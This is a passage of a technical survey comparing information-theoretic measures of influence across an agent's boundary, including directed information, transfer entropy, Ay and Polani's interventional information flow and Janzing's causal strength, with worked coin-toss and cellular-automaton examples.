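The engineer Hans Marko laid the groundwork in 1973 with a theory of two-way communication. According to the survey *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), Marko modelled two people in conversation as two random processes. He split the uncertainty about a person's next symbol into free information, which remains for someone who knows both people's pasts, and directed transinformation, which disappears when one learns the other person's past. He also applied the theory to records of two monkeys' behaviour, and called one animal a dictator when it both generated more free information than the other and transmitted more to it.

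F≤ₜ is everything a source F has produced up to and including tick t, and F<ₜ is everything it produced before t. Marko's transinformation from F to G is I(F<ₜ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ), in the limit of a long history. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* notes that this equals Schreiber's transfer entropy if the history used in the transfer entropy covers the whole memory of the process, so Marko defined essentially the same quantity 27 years before Schreiber.

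Massey took up the idea in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, in which the sender learns what came out of the channel and can adjust the next input. He defined the directed information from F to G over n ticks as

I(F→G) = Σₜ I(F≤ₜ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ)

Each term compares two forecasters of the symbol Gₜ. One has seen all of G's earlier symbols, and the other has also seen the source's symbols up to the present. The term is the difference in their average uncertainty, and the sum runs from the first tick to the last. The ordinary mutual information between the two sequences has almost the same expansion:

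I(F;G) = Σₜ I(F≤ₙ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ)

The formulas differ only in one index, which is t in Massey's sum and n in the mutual information. When the index is n, the better-informed forecaster also sees source symbols that come after Gₜ. This makes no difference without feedback, because later inputs then add no information about Gₜ beyond what the earlier ones give. With feedback, a later input may depend on Gₜ, so mutual information can count information the source received as information it sent.

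Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, use an example to show that mutual information can be high under feedback even when a channel can't carry a message. The channel flips each input bit with probability 1/2, so the output is a fair coin toss whatever the sender does. The sender always uses the previous output as the next input. After 100 uses, the inputs contain exact copies of the first 99 outputs, so the mutual information is 99 bits, or 0.99 bits per use, and the rate approaches 1 bit per use as the number of uses grows. The directed information from input to output is 0, because the inputs so far and the earlier outputs don't help to predict the next output.

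A weather diary has the same structure. If someone records each day's weather on the following day, the diary shares a lot of information with the weather but has no effect on it. A score for outward influence based on mutual information would therefore be high for the diarist.

Massey showed that the largest possible directed information per use of a channel with feedback is an upper bound on the rate at which anyone can send messages through it. Permuter and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of channels with a finite number of internal states, the capacity equals the limit of this maximum as the message grows longer.

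### Causal conditioning

Gerhard Kramer's 1998 thesis supplied the notation that most later work uses. Ordinary conditioning on a sequence makes the whole of it available at every tick. Kramer proposed making it available only as it arrives, and wrote this causal conditioning with a double bar:

H(G‖F) = Σₜ H(Gₜ | G<ₜ, F≤ₜ)

Directed information is then H(G) − H(G‖F), just as mutual information is H(G) − H(G|F). In the coin-flipping channel, the 100 outputs have an entropy of 100 bits. The complete list of inputs reveals every output except the last, so H(G|F) is 1 bit. But when the inputs arrive one at a time, none reveals a toss before it happens, so H(G‖F) is still 100 bits.

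A third sequence K can enter in the same way:

I(F→G‖K) = Σₜ I(F≤ₜ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ, K≤ₜ)

Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, argue that networks need this version, because the other members of a network can alter the apparent connection between any two. For an agent, the senses are the third sequence. The source is the environment E, the target is the inner block X = (V, A), and the sequence K is the passive boundary P. Since influence in Critch's world takes one tick to arrive, the forecast of each inner state should use records up to the tick before:

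I(E→X‖P) = Σₜ I(E≤ₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | X≤ₜ, P≤ₜ)

Each term of this sum is the full-history transfer entropy at tick t, which never exceeds Critch's one-step infiltration. Adding up n steps and dividing by n therefore gives

(1/n) I(E→X‖P) ≤ average infiltration over the n steps

The same inequality holds in the outward direction, with the viscera as source, (P, E) as target and the active boundary A as the third sequence. Tsur and colleagues report a general bound of this kind. For a process with finite memory, truncating the histories in the formula to a length that covers that memory never lowers the result. Critch's average is the case where the histories are truncated to one step.

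A low average infiltration thus guarantees a low rate of directed information, but the converse is false. In the fresh-coin world with a probe that copies the viscera, Critch's exfiltration is 1 bit per tick if the environment keeps no log of its tosses. But the directed information is 0, because every bit the probe copies was once a toss in the environment, and the formula conditions on the environment's entire history even if the environment no longer stores it.

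### The conservation law

Suppose that within each tick F produces its symbol first and G second. Massey and his co-author Massey proved in 2005 that the mutual information between the two sequences is the directed information one way plus the delayed directed information the other way:

I(F;G) = Σₜ I(F≤ₜ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ) + Σₜ I(G<ₜ ; Fₜ | F<ₜ)

Tsur and colleagues credit Marko with the first discussion of the law.

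The proof takes three steps. First, expand the joint entropy in the order in which the symbols appear, F₁, G₁, F₂, G₂ and so on:

H(F,G) = Σₜ H(Fₜ | F<ₜ, G<ₜ) + Σₜ H(Gₜ | G<ₜ, F≤ₜ)

Second, we expand each sequence's entropy as H(F) = Σₜ H(Fₜ | F<ₜ) and H(G) = Σₜ H(Gₜ | G<ₜ). Third, we substitute all of these into I(F;G) = H(F) + H(G) − H(F,G) and group the terms by symbol. The terms for Fₜ give I(G<ₜ ; Fₜ | F<ₜ), and the terms for Gₜ give I(F≤ₜ ; Gₜ | G<ₜ).

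Neither sum can be negative, so directed information never exceeds mutual information. Amblard and Michel restate Massey's theorem that the two measures are equal only when there is no feedback. In the coin-flipping channel, the forward sum is 0 bits and the backward sum is 99 bits, so the mutual information is 99 bits.

The mutual-copying world, where both directions are active, can be used to check that the two directed informations add up to the mutual information. With one copy in ten wrong (e = 0.1), the entropy of the viscera's record grows by h(2e(1 − e)) = h(0.18) = 0.680 bits per tick, and so does the entropy of the environment's record. Someone who has both records can predict each new bit with an error probability of 0.1, so the entropy of the joint record grows by 2h(0.1) = 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits per tick. The mutual information therefore grows by 0.680 + 0.680 − 0.938 = 0.422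 bits per tick. The directed information in each direction grows by the full-history transfer entropy, 0.211 bits per tick, and the two rates add up to 0.422.

This law doesn't hold for Critch's one-step scores. In the same world they are 0.531 bits per tick each way, a sum of 1.062, which is far more than the information the two histories share. If the copying is perfect and the two sides start from separate coin tosses, each side's bit crosses once, so the directed information reaches 1 bit in each direction and stops growing. The one-step scores keep adding 1 bit each way every tick.

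The law leads to a budget for everything that passes between an agent and its surroundings. Let Y be the outer block (P, E). If nothing random hits both sides in the same tick, and the two sides start out independent, the mutual information between the histories of X and Y is the inward sum plus the outward sum, each with one tick of delay. The chain rule then splits each of the sums in two:

I(Y≤ₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | X≤ₜ) = I(P≤ₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | X≤ₜ) + I(E≤ₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | X≤ₜ, P≤ₜ)

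I(X≤ₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Y≤ₜ) = I(A≤ₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Y≤ₜ) + I(V≤ₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Y≤ₜ, A≤ₜ)

The terms on the right are perception, infiltration, action and exfiltration, all in their full-history form.

| World | Perception | Infiltration | Action | Exfiltration | Total per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coins, sensor, no wire | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fresh coins, sensor and wire | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual copying, e = 0.1 | 0 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.422 |

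The total mutual information between an agent and its surroundings is the same with and without the wire, so it can't distinguish a sense organ from a breach. Only splitting the total into routes shows which of the two the information passed through.

### Influence within a tick

Massey's sum includes the source's current symbol Fₜ, which transfer entropy leaves out. Amblard and Michel show that directed information is therefore a sum of transfer-entropy terms plus what they call the instantaneous information exchange, Σₜ I(Fₜ ; Gₜ | F<ₜ, G<ₜ), which is the same in both directions. Massey's undelayed sums for the two directions add up to the mutual information plus this exchange.

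The instantaneous part detects events that both of Critch's scores miss, such as a burst of radiation that hits the viscera and the environment at once. If the same fresh random bit reaches both sides at every tick and nothing passes between them, Critch's scores are 0 in both directions and the instantaneous exchange is 1 bit per tick. The instantaneous exchange doesn't show which side influenced the other, and in this example neither did. It is best to report it separately, because adding it to infiltration would count a shared event as an intrusion.

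### What a bit buys

Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, give the measure three practical meanings. In one, a gambler bets on a series of horse races and reinvests all the winnings. To maximize long-run growth, the gambler divides the money among the horses in proportion to their chances, given everything known so far. If the gambler also receives tips as the races go on, the average gain in the base-2 logarithm of the final wealth is the directed information from the tips to the results.

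In the worked example, two horses race repeatedly, and each result depends only on the previous one. The previous winner wins again nine times in ten, and each tip names the right horse nine times in ten. The directed information from the tips to the results is then h(0.18) − h(0.1) = 0.211 bits per race. With the tips, the gambler's wealth grows by a factor about 16% larger per race, so after 100 races it is about two million times larger than without them. In a stock market, where several assets keep some value, directed information is only an upper bound on the gain.

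A gambler can place the same bet on an agent's next inner state. If the gambler has a full record of the system, reports on the environment increase the growth rate of the gambler's wealth by the rate of I(E→X‖P). If the gambler knows only the system's present state, the increase is Critch's average infiltration. In the perfect copying world with separate starting coins, the reports let the gambler without a record double the stake at every tick, while the gambler with a record already knows the next state.

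In data compression, directed information is the number of bits that side information saves when the sender must encode each symbol as it arrives. This holds to within one bit per symbol, which is too loose for a leak of 0.2 bits. Permuter and colleagues give a sharper result for storing two long records together, with a margin of about one bit for the entire file. A code designed as if F had no influence on G is too long by I(F→G), and one designed as if neither influenced the other is too long by the mutual information. For 1,000 ticks of the mutual-copying world at e = 0.1, the best code needs about 938 bits. A code that leaves out the environment's influence on the viscera needs about 1,149, and one that also leaves out the reverse influence needs about 1,360.

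Their third result concerns how to decide whether a sequence G was produced in response to F or came from elsewhere with the same statistics. If an investigator caps the probability of missing a real influence at a fixed level, the probability of detecting one that isn't there shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −nR, where n is the number of ticks and R is the rate of directed information from F to G. Reducing that probability to one in a million takes about 94 ticks at 0.211 bits per tick and about 2,000 at 0.01 bits per tick. The theorem assumes that the investigator knows the probabilities under both hypotheses, which few people studying a real boundary do.

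### Leaks and penalties

Exfiltration is similar to the computer security problem of measuring how much a protocol reveals about a secret when two parties take turns. Mário Alvim, Miguel Andrés and Catuscia Palamidessi used directed information to measure leakage in such protocols. For example, suppose an auction site displays a random price, high or low, in each of 100 rounds, and a bidder privately notes each price in the next round. The bidder also tosses a private coin every round, and a flaw in the site publishes the result every fourth round. The mutual information between the bidder's private data and the public record is 99 + 25 = 124 bits, which includes the 99 prices the bidder copied from the site. The directed information from the bidder to the site is 25 bits, one for each published coin toss.

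The right figure depends on what the bidder wants to protect. If the notes themselves are the secret, 124 bits is the better figure, because an observer who knows the bidder's habit can reconstruct 99 of the notes from the public prices. For exfiltration, the relevant figure is the 25 bits that the bidder's side released, since the observer can infer the rest from the prices.

Tsur and colleagues report that when a control system's sensor and controller are in different places, directed information characterises the trade-off between how well the system performs and how much the sensor has to send. Takashi Tanaka, Henrik Sandberg, Mikael Skoglund and colleagues used transfer entropy and directed information in control problems, as a penalty or a measure of privacy loss.

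In a toy case, a controller has to match a fresh fair coin toss at each tick and loses 1 point for every miss. To miss with probability e, it needs at least 1 − h(e) bits about the toss. If it also loses λ points for each bit, it does best with e = 1/(1 + 2^(1/λ)). At λ = 0.25 it takes in 0.68 bits per tick and misses about 6% of the tosses, and at λ = 1 it takes in 0.08 bits and misses a third. The designer of an agent with a boundary could penalize I(E→X‖P) alone, so that the agent loses points only for information that comes in by a route other than perception.

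### Totals and estimates

Because every term of the sum is zero or positive, directed information never decreases as the interaction gets longer. A single breach of 1 bit therefore adds 1 bit to the total whether the agent lives for 100 ticks or a million, while an average over a million ticks would hide it. But a seepage of 0.001 bits per tick also adds up to 1,000 bits after a million ticks, so totals are comparable only between interactions of the same length. For processes whose statistics do not change over time, researchers usually divide by n and report the rate.

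Estimating either one from data is hard. The simplest method counts how often each combination of symbols occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula, but it works only with finitely many symbols. Tsur and colleagues report that, for processes with finite memory, the error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length when there is a real influence, and to the length itself when there is none. Methods that assume less about the process, including those based on neural networks, need more data and have weaker guarantees.

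Two processes can jointly have a memory of one step while the target on its own has a much longer one, because its older states carry information about the source. An estimate that cuts the target's history short is then too high. Critch's score avoids this problem because it measures a different quantity, which conditions on a single step by definition.

### Watching a sequence and setting it

Directed information uses only observed probabilities, but it has a precise link to experiments. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, considers systems whose variables have a fixed order in time and whose random disturbances are independent of one another. The joint probability of two sequences is then a product of two parts, one with the factors that produce F from the past and one with the factors that produce G. When an experimenter sets the whole sequence F by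 hand, the first part disappears and the second stays as it was. The second part is Kramer's causally conditioned probability, so

p(g‖f) = p(g | do(f))

An analyst who has observed both sequences can therefore calculate what would happen to the target if someone set the source's values, as long as the data include enough of the relevant combinations and the disturbances are independent.

Directed information does not necessarily measure the effect of an intervention. Raginsky shows that the average relative entropy between the forecast of G from an observed F and the forecast of G from a dictated F is the directed information in the reverse direction, from G's past to F. If this reverse flow is zero, the two forecasts are the same. In the barometer example, the observed forecast of a storm is 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the needle, and the dictated forecast is always 0.45. The average relative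 entropy between the two is 0.40 bits, which is the whole mutual information between needle and storm, because the needle has no effect on storms.

The forward flow is the average of log₂ [p(G | do(F)) / p(G)]. The numerator describes an experiment, but the average is taken over the pairs of sequences that occur without intervention, so the forward flow has the same blind spots as transfer entropy. When one coin toss sets both sides of the copying world, the numerator gives the correct probabilities for how the viscera would respond if an experimenter set the environment. But in every history that occurs, the environment's bit matches the viscera's own, so the numerator equals the denominator and the average is 0.

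Raginsky also uses the measure to decide when observations can replace an experiment. If the source does not affect a set of variables Z, and the reverse flow is zero once Z is known, an analyst can calculate the effect of setting the source by making a separate forecast for each value of Z and averaging the forecasts according to how often each value occurs. Once the air pressure is known, a storm is equally likely whether someone pushes the needle to a reading or sees it there, so an analyst with a record of the pressure can work out the 0.45 without touching the needle. *An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) objects that Raginsky says very little about identifiability, the general question of which effects one can calculate from observations, and that his rules are less general than Pearl's. The objection matters most when parts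 of the world are missing from the record. An observer who has all four of Critch's parts also has the direct causes of each, and observing those is enough to calculate the effects.

Without a record of the agent's senses, a hidden common cause looks like a flow. For example, a radio station broadcasts a fresh random bit at every tick. A tape recorder stores each bit as it arrives, while the agent hears the bit and stores it in its viscera one tick later. If the analyst has only the histories of the tape and the viscera, the directed information from the recorder to the viscera is 1 bit per tick, and in the opposite direction it is 0. Yet destroying the recorder would change nothing inside the agent. The apparent direction arises only because the recorder stores each bit first, and an agent whose viscera stored the bits before the recorder did would seem to control the tape.

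## Interventional information flow: setting variables instead of watching them

An experimenter could settle the case of the tape recorder by writing random bits onto the tape and checking the agent's viscera for any trace of them. Ay and Polani (preprint 2006, published 2008) built a measure called information flow on experiments of this kind. It is mutual information calculated from the probabilities that hold when someone sets the variables rather than only observing them.

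### A tracer in a river

Hydrologists trace where a river's water goes by adding a dye or radioactive tracer upstream and looking for it downstream. This works because the river doesn't normally contain the tracer, so any that turns up came from the injection. Ay and Polani consider doing the same with information, by adding random noise that is independent of the rest of the system and measuring how much mutual information each part then shares with it.

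The comparison with water fails because information, unlike water, is not additive. A hydrologist can add a little dye, see where it goes and scale the result up to the whole river. Suppose instead that a wire copies a fair coin toss perfectly, and someone adds noise by flipping the bit on the wire at random one time in a hundred. The output is a fair coin toss whether or not the flip happened, so it shares 0 bits with the noise, although the wire carries 1 bit. Ay and Polani therefore keep the system's own variation and use its causal diagram to calculate the effects of setting particular variables.

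### Causal independence

Every variable in a causal diagram has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its direct causes. The product of all the mechanisms is the probability of a state of the whole system. If someone sets a group of variables C to the values c, their own mechanisms drop out of the product, and the probability of the other variables D is

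p(d | do(c)) = Π p(dᵢ | direct causes of Dᵢ)

where the product runs over the variables in D.

Ay and Polani use "impose" to mean fixing a variable by intervention. B is causally independent of A imposing S if, once someone has set S, changing the value they set for A does not change the probabilities of B. The definition covers every combination of values, including those that never occur on their own, because the mechanisms determine what would happen in those cases too. Causal independence is not symmetric. Setting the air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but setting the needle does not change the pressure.

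Setting a variable can give a different result from conditioning on it. Suppose a record shows whether two independent coin tosses match. Given the record, the tosses share 1 bit of information, but overwriting the record leaves them independent. Neither toss has any causal effect on the other.

Ay and Polani's main theorem is that every directed path from A to B in the diagram passes through S if and only if, for every choice of mechanisms on that diagram, B is causally independent of A imposing S.

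To prove the "only if" part, suppose S intercepts every directed path, and collect all the variables A can reach by a directed path that avoids S. B is not among them, and no variable outside both this collection and S has a direct cause inside the collection. The collection's mechanisms therefore sum to 1 and drop out of the probability of B, along with A. For the "if" part, suppose some directed path avoids S. Let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and let every other variable be a coin toss. B then contains a copy of A whatever value S has, so B is not causally independent of A.

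### The formula

The information flow from A to B imposing S is

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ p(a | do(s)) Σ_b p(b | do(a,s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a,s)) / Σₐ′ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′,s)) ]

The numerator is the forecast of B by someone who knows which value the experimenter gave to A, and the denominator is the forecast by someone who knows only S. According to *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), the flow for a given s is the mutual information between A and B when S is set to s and A is randomised with probability p(a | do(s)). The experimenter thus gives A the values it would have taken anyway, at the same frequencies, but chooses them at random. The flow is then averaged over s.

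If S is empty, the flow measures the total effect of A on B, and if S contains every other variable, it measures the direct effect. For a single Markov chain, Ay and Polani show that the flow from a stretch of the past to a stretch of the future equals the ordinary mutual information between them. Setting variables gives a different result from watching them only when the system has several interacting parts. A positive flow implies a directed path from A to B that avoids S.

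### Two examples of imposing a node

Ay and Polani's diamond has four one-bit variables, W, X, Y and Z. (These are single variables, not Critch's blocks.) W is a fair coin toss, X and Y each copy W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. X and Y always match, so Z is always 0. A constant shares no information with anything, so an observer finds that I(W;Z|Y) = 0 however long they watch.

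If an experimenter sets Y to 0, W is still a fair coin toss, because Y has no effect on it. X still copies W, so Z now equals W. If the experimenter sets Y to 1, Z is the opposite of W. Either way, Z determines W, so the flow from W to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit. With nothing imposed, the flow is 0, because the influence of W through X cancels its influence through Y.

Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. Some sound leaks through the ear cups, a microphone also picks it up, and the headphones play the opposite sound, so the ear receives almost nothing. Covering the microphone makes the leak audible. Two streams of water that meet can't cancel each other as the two influences in the diamond do. Ay and Polani give the increase in information flow from setting a node's value as a typical example of how information flow differs from the flow of matter.

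In their channel-splitting example, imposing an intermediate variable Y reduces the flow from X to Z. X consists of two bits, X₁ and X₂, and the target Z also has two bits. One bit of Z copies X₁ directly, while X₂ reaches the other through Y. The total flow from X to Z is H(X), and the flow when Y is imposed is H(X₁). If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses, these flows are 2 bits and 1 bit.

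A boundary score should make this separation, with X as the environment, Y as the senses and Z as the interior. Imposing values on the senses blocks influence through them and leaves influence by any other route. Conditioning on the senses doesn't always isolate that remaining influence. If one toss determines both X₁ and X₂, the flow from X to Z with Y imposed is still 1 bit, but I(X;Z|Y) is 0, because Y already reveals the bit that reached Z directly. This is also why the wire into the viscera scored low in slow weather.

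*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) classifies this flow as a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the source when we hold the intermediate variable at a chosen value. The measure has no counterpart to Pearl's natural direct effect, in which the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had if the source had not changed. It also can't provide the natural indirect effect, which would measure how much of an agent's response came through its senses. The controlled effect is the relevant one for infiltration.

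### The flow across a boundary

For the inward direction, the source is Eₜ, the target is the next inner block Xₜ₊₁ and the imposed set is Sₜ, the system's full present state. Critch's diagram has no arrows within a time step. Eₜ and Sₜ may be correlated, because both depend on the previous state of the world, but neither influences the other. Setting Sₜ therefore leaves Eₜ with its ordinary distribution:

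p(e | do(s)) = p(e)

Sₜ and Eₜ together include every direct cause of the next inner block, so its probability after someone sets both is given by the transition rule, T(x′ | s, e). Substituting these into the formula gives the inward flow:

Σₛ p(s) Σₑ p(e) Σₓ′ T(x′ | s,e) log₂ [ T(x′ | s,e) / Σₑ′ p(e′) T(x′ | s,e′) ]

This is Critch's conditional mutual information I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Sₜ), except that s and e are drawn independently instead of from their observed joint distribution.

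For the outward direction, the source is Vₜ, the target is the next outer block Yₜ₊₁ = (P, E)ₜ₊₁ and the imposed set is (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ). Setting these three doesn't change Vₜ, so the outward flow is

Σ p(a,p,e) Σᵥ p(v) Σᵧ′ T(y′ | v,a,p,e) log₂ [ T(y′ | v,a,p,e) / Σᵥ′ p(v′) T(y′ | v′,a,p,e) ]

where T now gives the probabilities of the next perceptions and environment. The actions, perceptions and environment keep their usual joint distribution, and only their correlation with the viscera disappears.

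| World | Crossing | Critch's score | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, no wire | inward | 0 | 0 |
| Wire, fresh coins | inward | 1 | 1 |
| Wire, weather that persists nine times in ten | inward | 0.47 | 1 |
| Wire, weather fixed by one toss at the start | inward | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect mutual copying, one toss sets both sides | inward | 0 | 1 |
| Probe in the viscera, environment logs its tosses | outward | 0 | 1 |

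In the last four rows, the system or the environment already holds information about what crosses, which lowers Critch's score but doesn't affect the flow. For a perfect wire, the difference between the two scores is exactly the mutual information between Eₜ and Sₜ, which is 0.53 bits when the weather stays the same nine times in ten. Flow also stays constant when the two sides start synchronized and drift apart. In the copying world with an error rate of 0.01, Critch's score rises from 0 to about 0.92 bits over a hundred ticks, while the flow is 0.92 bits from the beginning.

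### What the calculation requires

The flow depends on how the transition rule treats combinations of S and E that may never occur. When one toss sets both the viscera's bit and the environment's bit in the copying world, the two always match, so observation can't show what happens when they differ. Janzing and colleagues argue more generally that even someone who knows the causal diagram can't learn from observation how a mechanism treats a combination of causes that never occurs.

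Ay and Polani illustrate this with two worlds. In one, each side copies the other's last bit at every step, and in the other, each side inverts its own last bit. If the two sides start with opposite bits, both worlds produce the same alternating sequences. The one-step flow is 1 bit in the first world and 0 in the second, and an experimenter could tell them apart by flipping a single bit.

Someone who knows the rule, for instance because the agent runs in a simulation, can evaluate T in any state without an experiment. Otherwise an experimenter has to intervene, but measuring the inward flow takes less intervention than its formula suggests. If the experimenter sets only Eₜ, drawing its values at random from p(e), and leaves Sₜ alone, then S and E are independent in the trial. Critch's ordinary formula, applied to the trial's data, then equals the inward flow, without anyone having to set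 the agent's interior. Measuring the outward flow does require randomising the interior, because its source is the viscera. This is feasible for a program but not for most organisms.

An observer who cannot intervene may be able to adjust the records instead. Critch's four parts include all the direct causes of the next state, so the observed frequencies p(x′ | s,e) equal T wherever the pair (s, e) occurs. The observer only has to correct for how often each pair occurs, by weighting every record by p(e)/p(e | s). In weather that persists nine times in ten, a record in which the weather has just changed gets a weight of 5 and any other record gets 0.56. These weights raise the wire's score from 0.47 to 1 bit. If the weather never changes, this adjustment is impossible because there are no records of a change to weight.

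The adjustment fails if the record omits a relevant part of the world. In the slow-weather world without a wire, an observer with no record of the sensor found an apparent infiltration of 0.21 bits. Weighting the records as above increases this false reading to 0.27 bits. A randomised trial would give 0 bits even without a record of the sensor, because the experimenter's choice of Eₜ is unrelated to what the sensor already holds.

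### When a zero is conclusive

The flow is an average of relative entropies, so it is zero exactly when every term with a positive weight is zero. If every value of S and every value of E has positive probability, zero flow means that, for each s, T(x′ | s,e) is the same for every e. The environment can then affect the next inner block only through what S already holds.

A zero flow doesn't rule out a causal effect at values with probability zero, because their terms carry no weight. Ay and Polani state in the preprint that a zero flow implies causal independence if every value of S has a positive probability. Every value of the source must have a positive probability too. If a wire copies an environment that always has the value 0, the flow through it is 0, because the other value has no weight. Likewise, the cell with no defence against a toxin still scores zero if the toxin never appears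 under φ. Intervening instead of observing doesn't help here, because Ay and Polani's experimenter draws values only from those that occur naturally.

Replacing p(s) and p(e) with distributions that give every value positive probability, such as uniform ones, fixes this. A score of zero is then as strong as Critch requires of an exact decision rule. But a positive score no longer measures how much information crosses in practice, because it depends on inputs that the analyst picked.

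A finite experiment can also miss states that the intervention distribution covers. Suppose that one environmental state in a thousand contains the toxin, and that the toxin flips a bit in the viscera. With uniform inputs, the flow is about 0.011 bits. An experimenter who draws environments at random a thousand times has a 37% chance of never drawing the toxin, and would then report zero flow.

### Cellular automata

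Lizier and Prokopenko compared flow with transfer entropy in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* by applying both to elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed eight-entry table sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps under rule 54 (the number encodes the table) and saw similar patterns under rules 110 and 18. Rule 54 produces a regular background that repeats every four steps or fewer, and disturbances called gliders travel across it and collide.

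They measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour, on average over the whole run:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 steps of the target's past | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioned on the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| The same, with only 1 step of the target's past | 0.521 |
| Information flow, imposing the target and its other neighbour | 0.523 |

Lizier and Prokopenko calculated the log ratio inside transfer entropy and information flow separately for every cell and time step. With a 16-step history, transfer entropy was close to zero in the background, where a cell's own past predicts its next state, and reached more than 9 bits in the gliders. Information flow never exceeded 1.07 bits and was about equally strong in both, because the same rule table applies to every cell and changing a neighbour would change the outcome in the background too.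 They regard both results as correct, since transfer entropy picks out the places where a cell's own history doesn't predict what happens, and information flow shows where one cell can change another.

A cell two places away can't influence the target within one step. The information flow from such cells was zero, but their transfer entropy was still positive because their states correlate with those of the true neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko needed the rule table to calculate the zero flow, because the run never produced all the combinations of cells that the formula uses.

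The measures nearly agree in the last two rows of the table. According to Lizier and Prokopenko, agreement requires that the transfer entropy condition on exactly the target's direct causes, that every combination of source and conditions occur, and that the source have the same distribution whether one observes the conditions or imposes them. The last requirement almost holds in rule 54, where the source cell has only 0.01 bits of mutual information with the cells in the conditions, compared with 0.03 bits in rule 110 and 0.13 in rule 18. Critch's one-step infiltration conditions on exactly the direct causes by definition, so it equals the inward flow whenever Eₜ and Sₜ are independent. An observer with a full record can estimate the mutual information between Eₜ and Sₜ, and a large value is a reason to distrust the infiltration as a measure of causal effect.

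Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow to establish the true causes, then transfer entropy to measure what those causes transfer. If neither intervention nor adjustment is feasible, they would accept transfer entropy as a substitute for flow, using the shortest adequate history and conditioning on all other causes. They warn that this substitute can fail badly when crucial combinations are missing from the records. For example, if a short circuit starts a fire only near inflammable material, the link can't be inferred from records that never show the two together without another possible cause of fire.

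### The objections of Janzing and colleagues

Janzing and colleagues call Ay and Polani's flow an unsatisfactory measure of causal strength because it conflicts with conditions they consider natural, although they don't claim that every reasonable measure has to meet them. In their example, Z is a fair coin toss, X is a faulty copy of Z, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 otherwise. If an experimenter sets only X, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value X has, so the flow from X to Y is 0. Yet someone who knows Z can learn up to 1 bit about Y from X, and a causal graph without the arrow from X to Y couldn't explain that dependence.

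This objection applies only to the flow with no imposed variables. The boundary score imposes all of Sₜ, which includes every other direct cause of the next inner block, so it fully counts the joint influence of inside and outside. For example, when the environment's coin decides whether the interior's bit flips, the inward flow is 1 bit.

Their other objection concerns the effect of setting Z. If Z causes X, setting Z also fixes X except for copying errors, and the flow from X to Y is h(e), the uncertainty left by an error rate of e, which is 0.47 bits at e = 0.1. If X is the original toss and Z is the faulty copy, setting Z doesn't affect X, and the flow is 1 bit. The observed probabilities and the mechanism that produces Y are the same in both cases, so Janzing and colleagues argue that the strength of the arrow from X to Y should be the same too. They add that when Z causes X, the flow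 falls to zero as the copying becomes perfect, although the arrow remains essential to how Y behaves.

Neither complaint holds when S and E belong to the same time step. Sₜ and Eₜ do not cause each other, so p(e | do(s)) equals p(e), and the score depends only on the transition rule and the separate distributions of S and E. In their example, with E in place of X and the interior in place of Z, the flow is 1 bit at every error rate.

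The same complaint applies if someone imposes the system's past as well as its present. Past states of the system can influence the present environment, so setting them also changes or fixes the source. Ay and Polani impose one side's whole history in their version of the copying example and report a flow of 1 bit. By their formula, the flow is 1 bit only at the first step. After that it is 0, because the other side's present bit is a copy of a bit the experimenter has already set and so no longer varies. If one copy in ten is wrong, imposing the history gives 0.211 bits, which equals the full-history transfer entropy that the flow was supposed to improve on. A boundary score should therefore be computed by imposing only the system's present state. The same problem would arise if time steps were long enough for the environment to react to an action within a single step.

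### Flows do not add up

Transfer entropy and directed information obey a chain rule, which made it possible to divide everything that enters an agent into perception and infiltration. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that Ay and Polani's flow has no such rule. In the diamond, the flow from X and Y together to Z is 0, because X and Y always match and Z never varies. A chain rule would make this equal to the flow from X to Z plus the flow from Y to Z with X imposed, which are 0 and 1 bit. An inward flow of 0.5 bits therefore cannot be treated as half of a 1-bit total. The 2020 paper proposes another measure that satisfies the chain rule and requires no intervention.

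Drawing S and E independently can also make the score too low, because it removes the correlation that an attacker creates by waiting for the right moment. Suppose that a door into the viscera opens at one tick in a hundred, on a schedule that a burglar knows. While the door is open, the burglar sends in a fresh random bit, and at all other times the environment's bit is 0. Critch's infiltration is 0.01 bits per tick, because a full bit enters at one tick in a hundred. The flow is computed with the environment's bit drawn independently of the door, so even when the door is open, the bit is 1 with probability only 0.005. The flow is therefore 0.01 × h(0.005), or about 0.00045 bits per tick, roughly a twentieth of the infiltration.

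## Causal strength: cutting the arrows that cross

Ay and Polani's flow underrated the burglar because their method draws new values for variables. Janzing and colleagues instead intervene on the arrows between variables. They define the causal strength of a set of arrows as the relative entropy between the world's actual probabilities and the probabilities it would have if someone cut those arrows.

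A causal diagram of a real system has to leave out some influences, so drawing one requires an objective way to tell weak arrows from strong ones. Critch's diagram deliberately omits four arrows, and their strength is a natural measure of how inaccurate the diagram is.

### Five conditions on a measure

Janzing and colleagues begin with five postulates. Let an arrow run from a source F to a target G, and let K be all of G's other direct causes.

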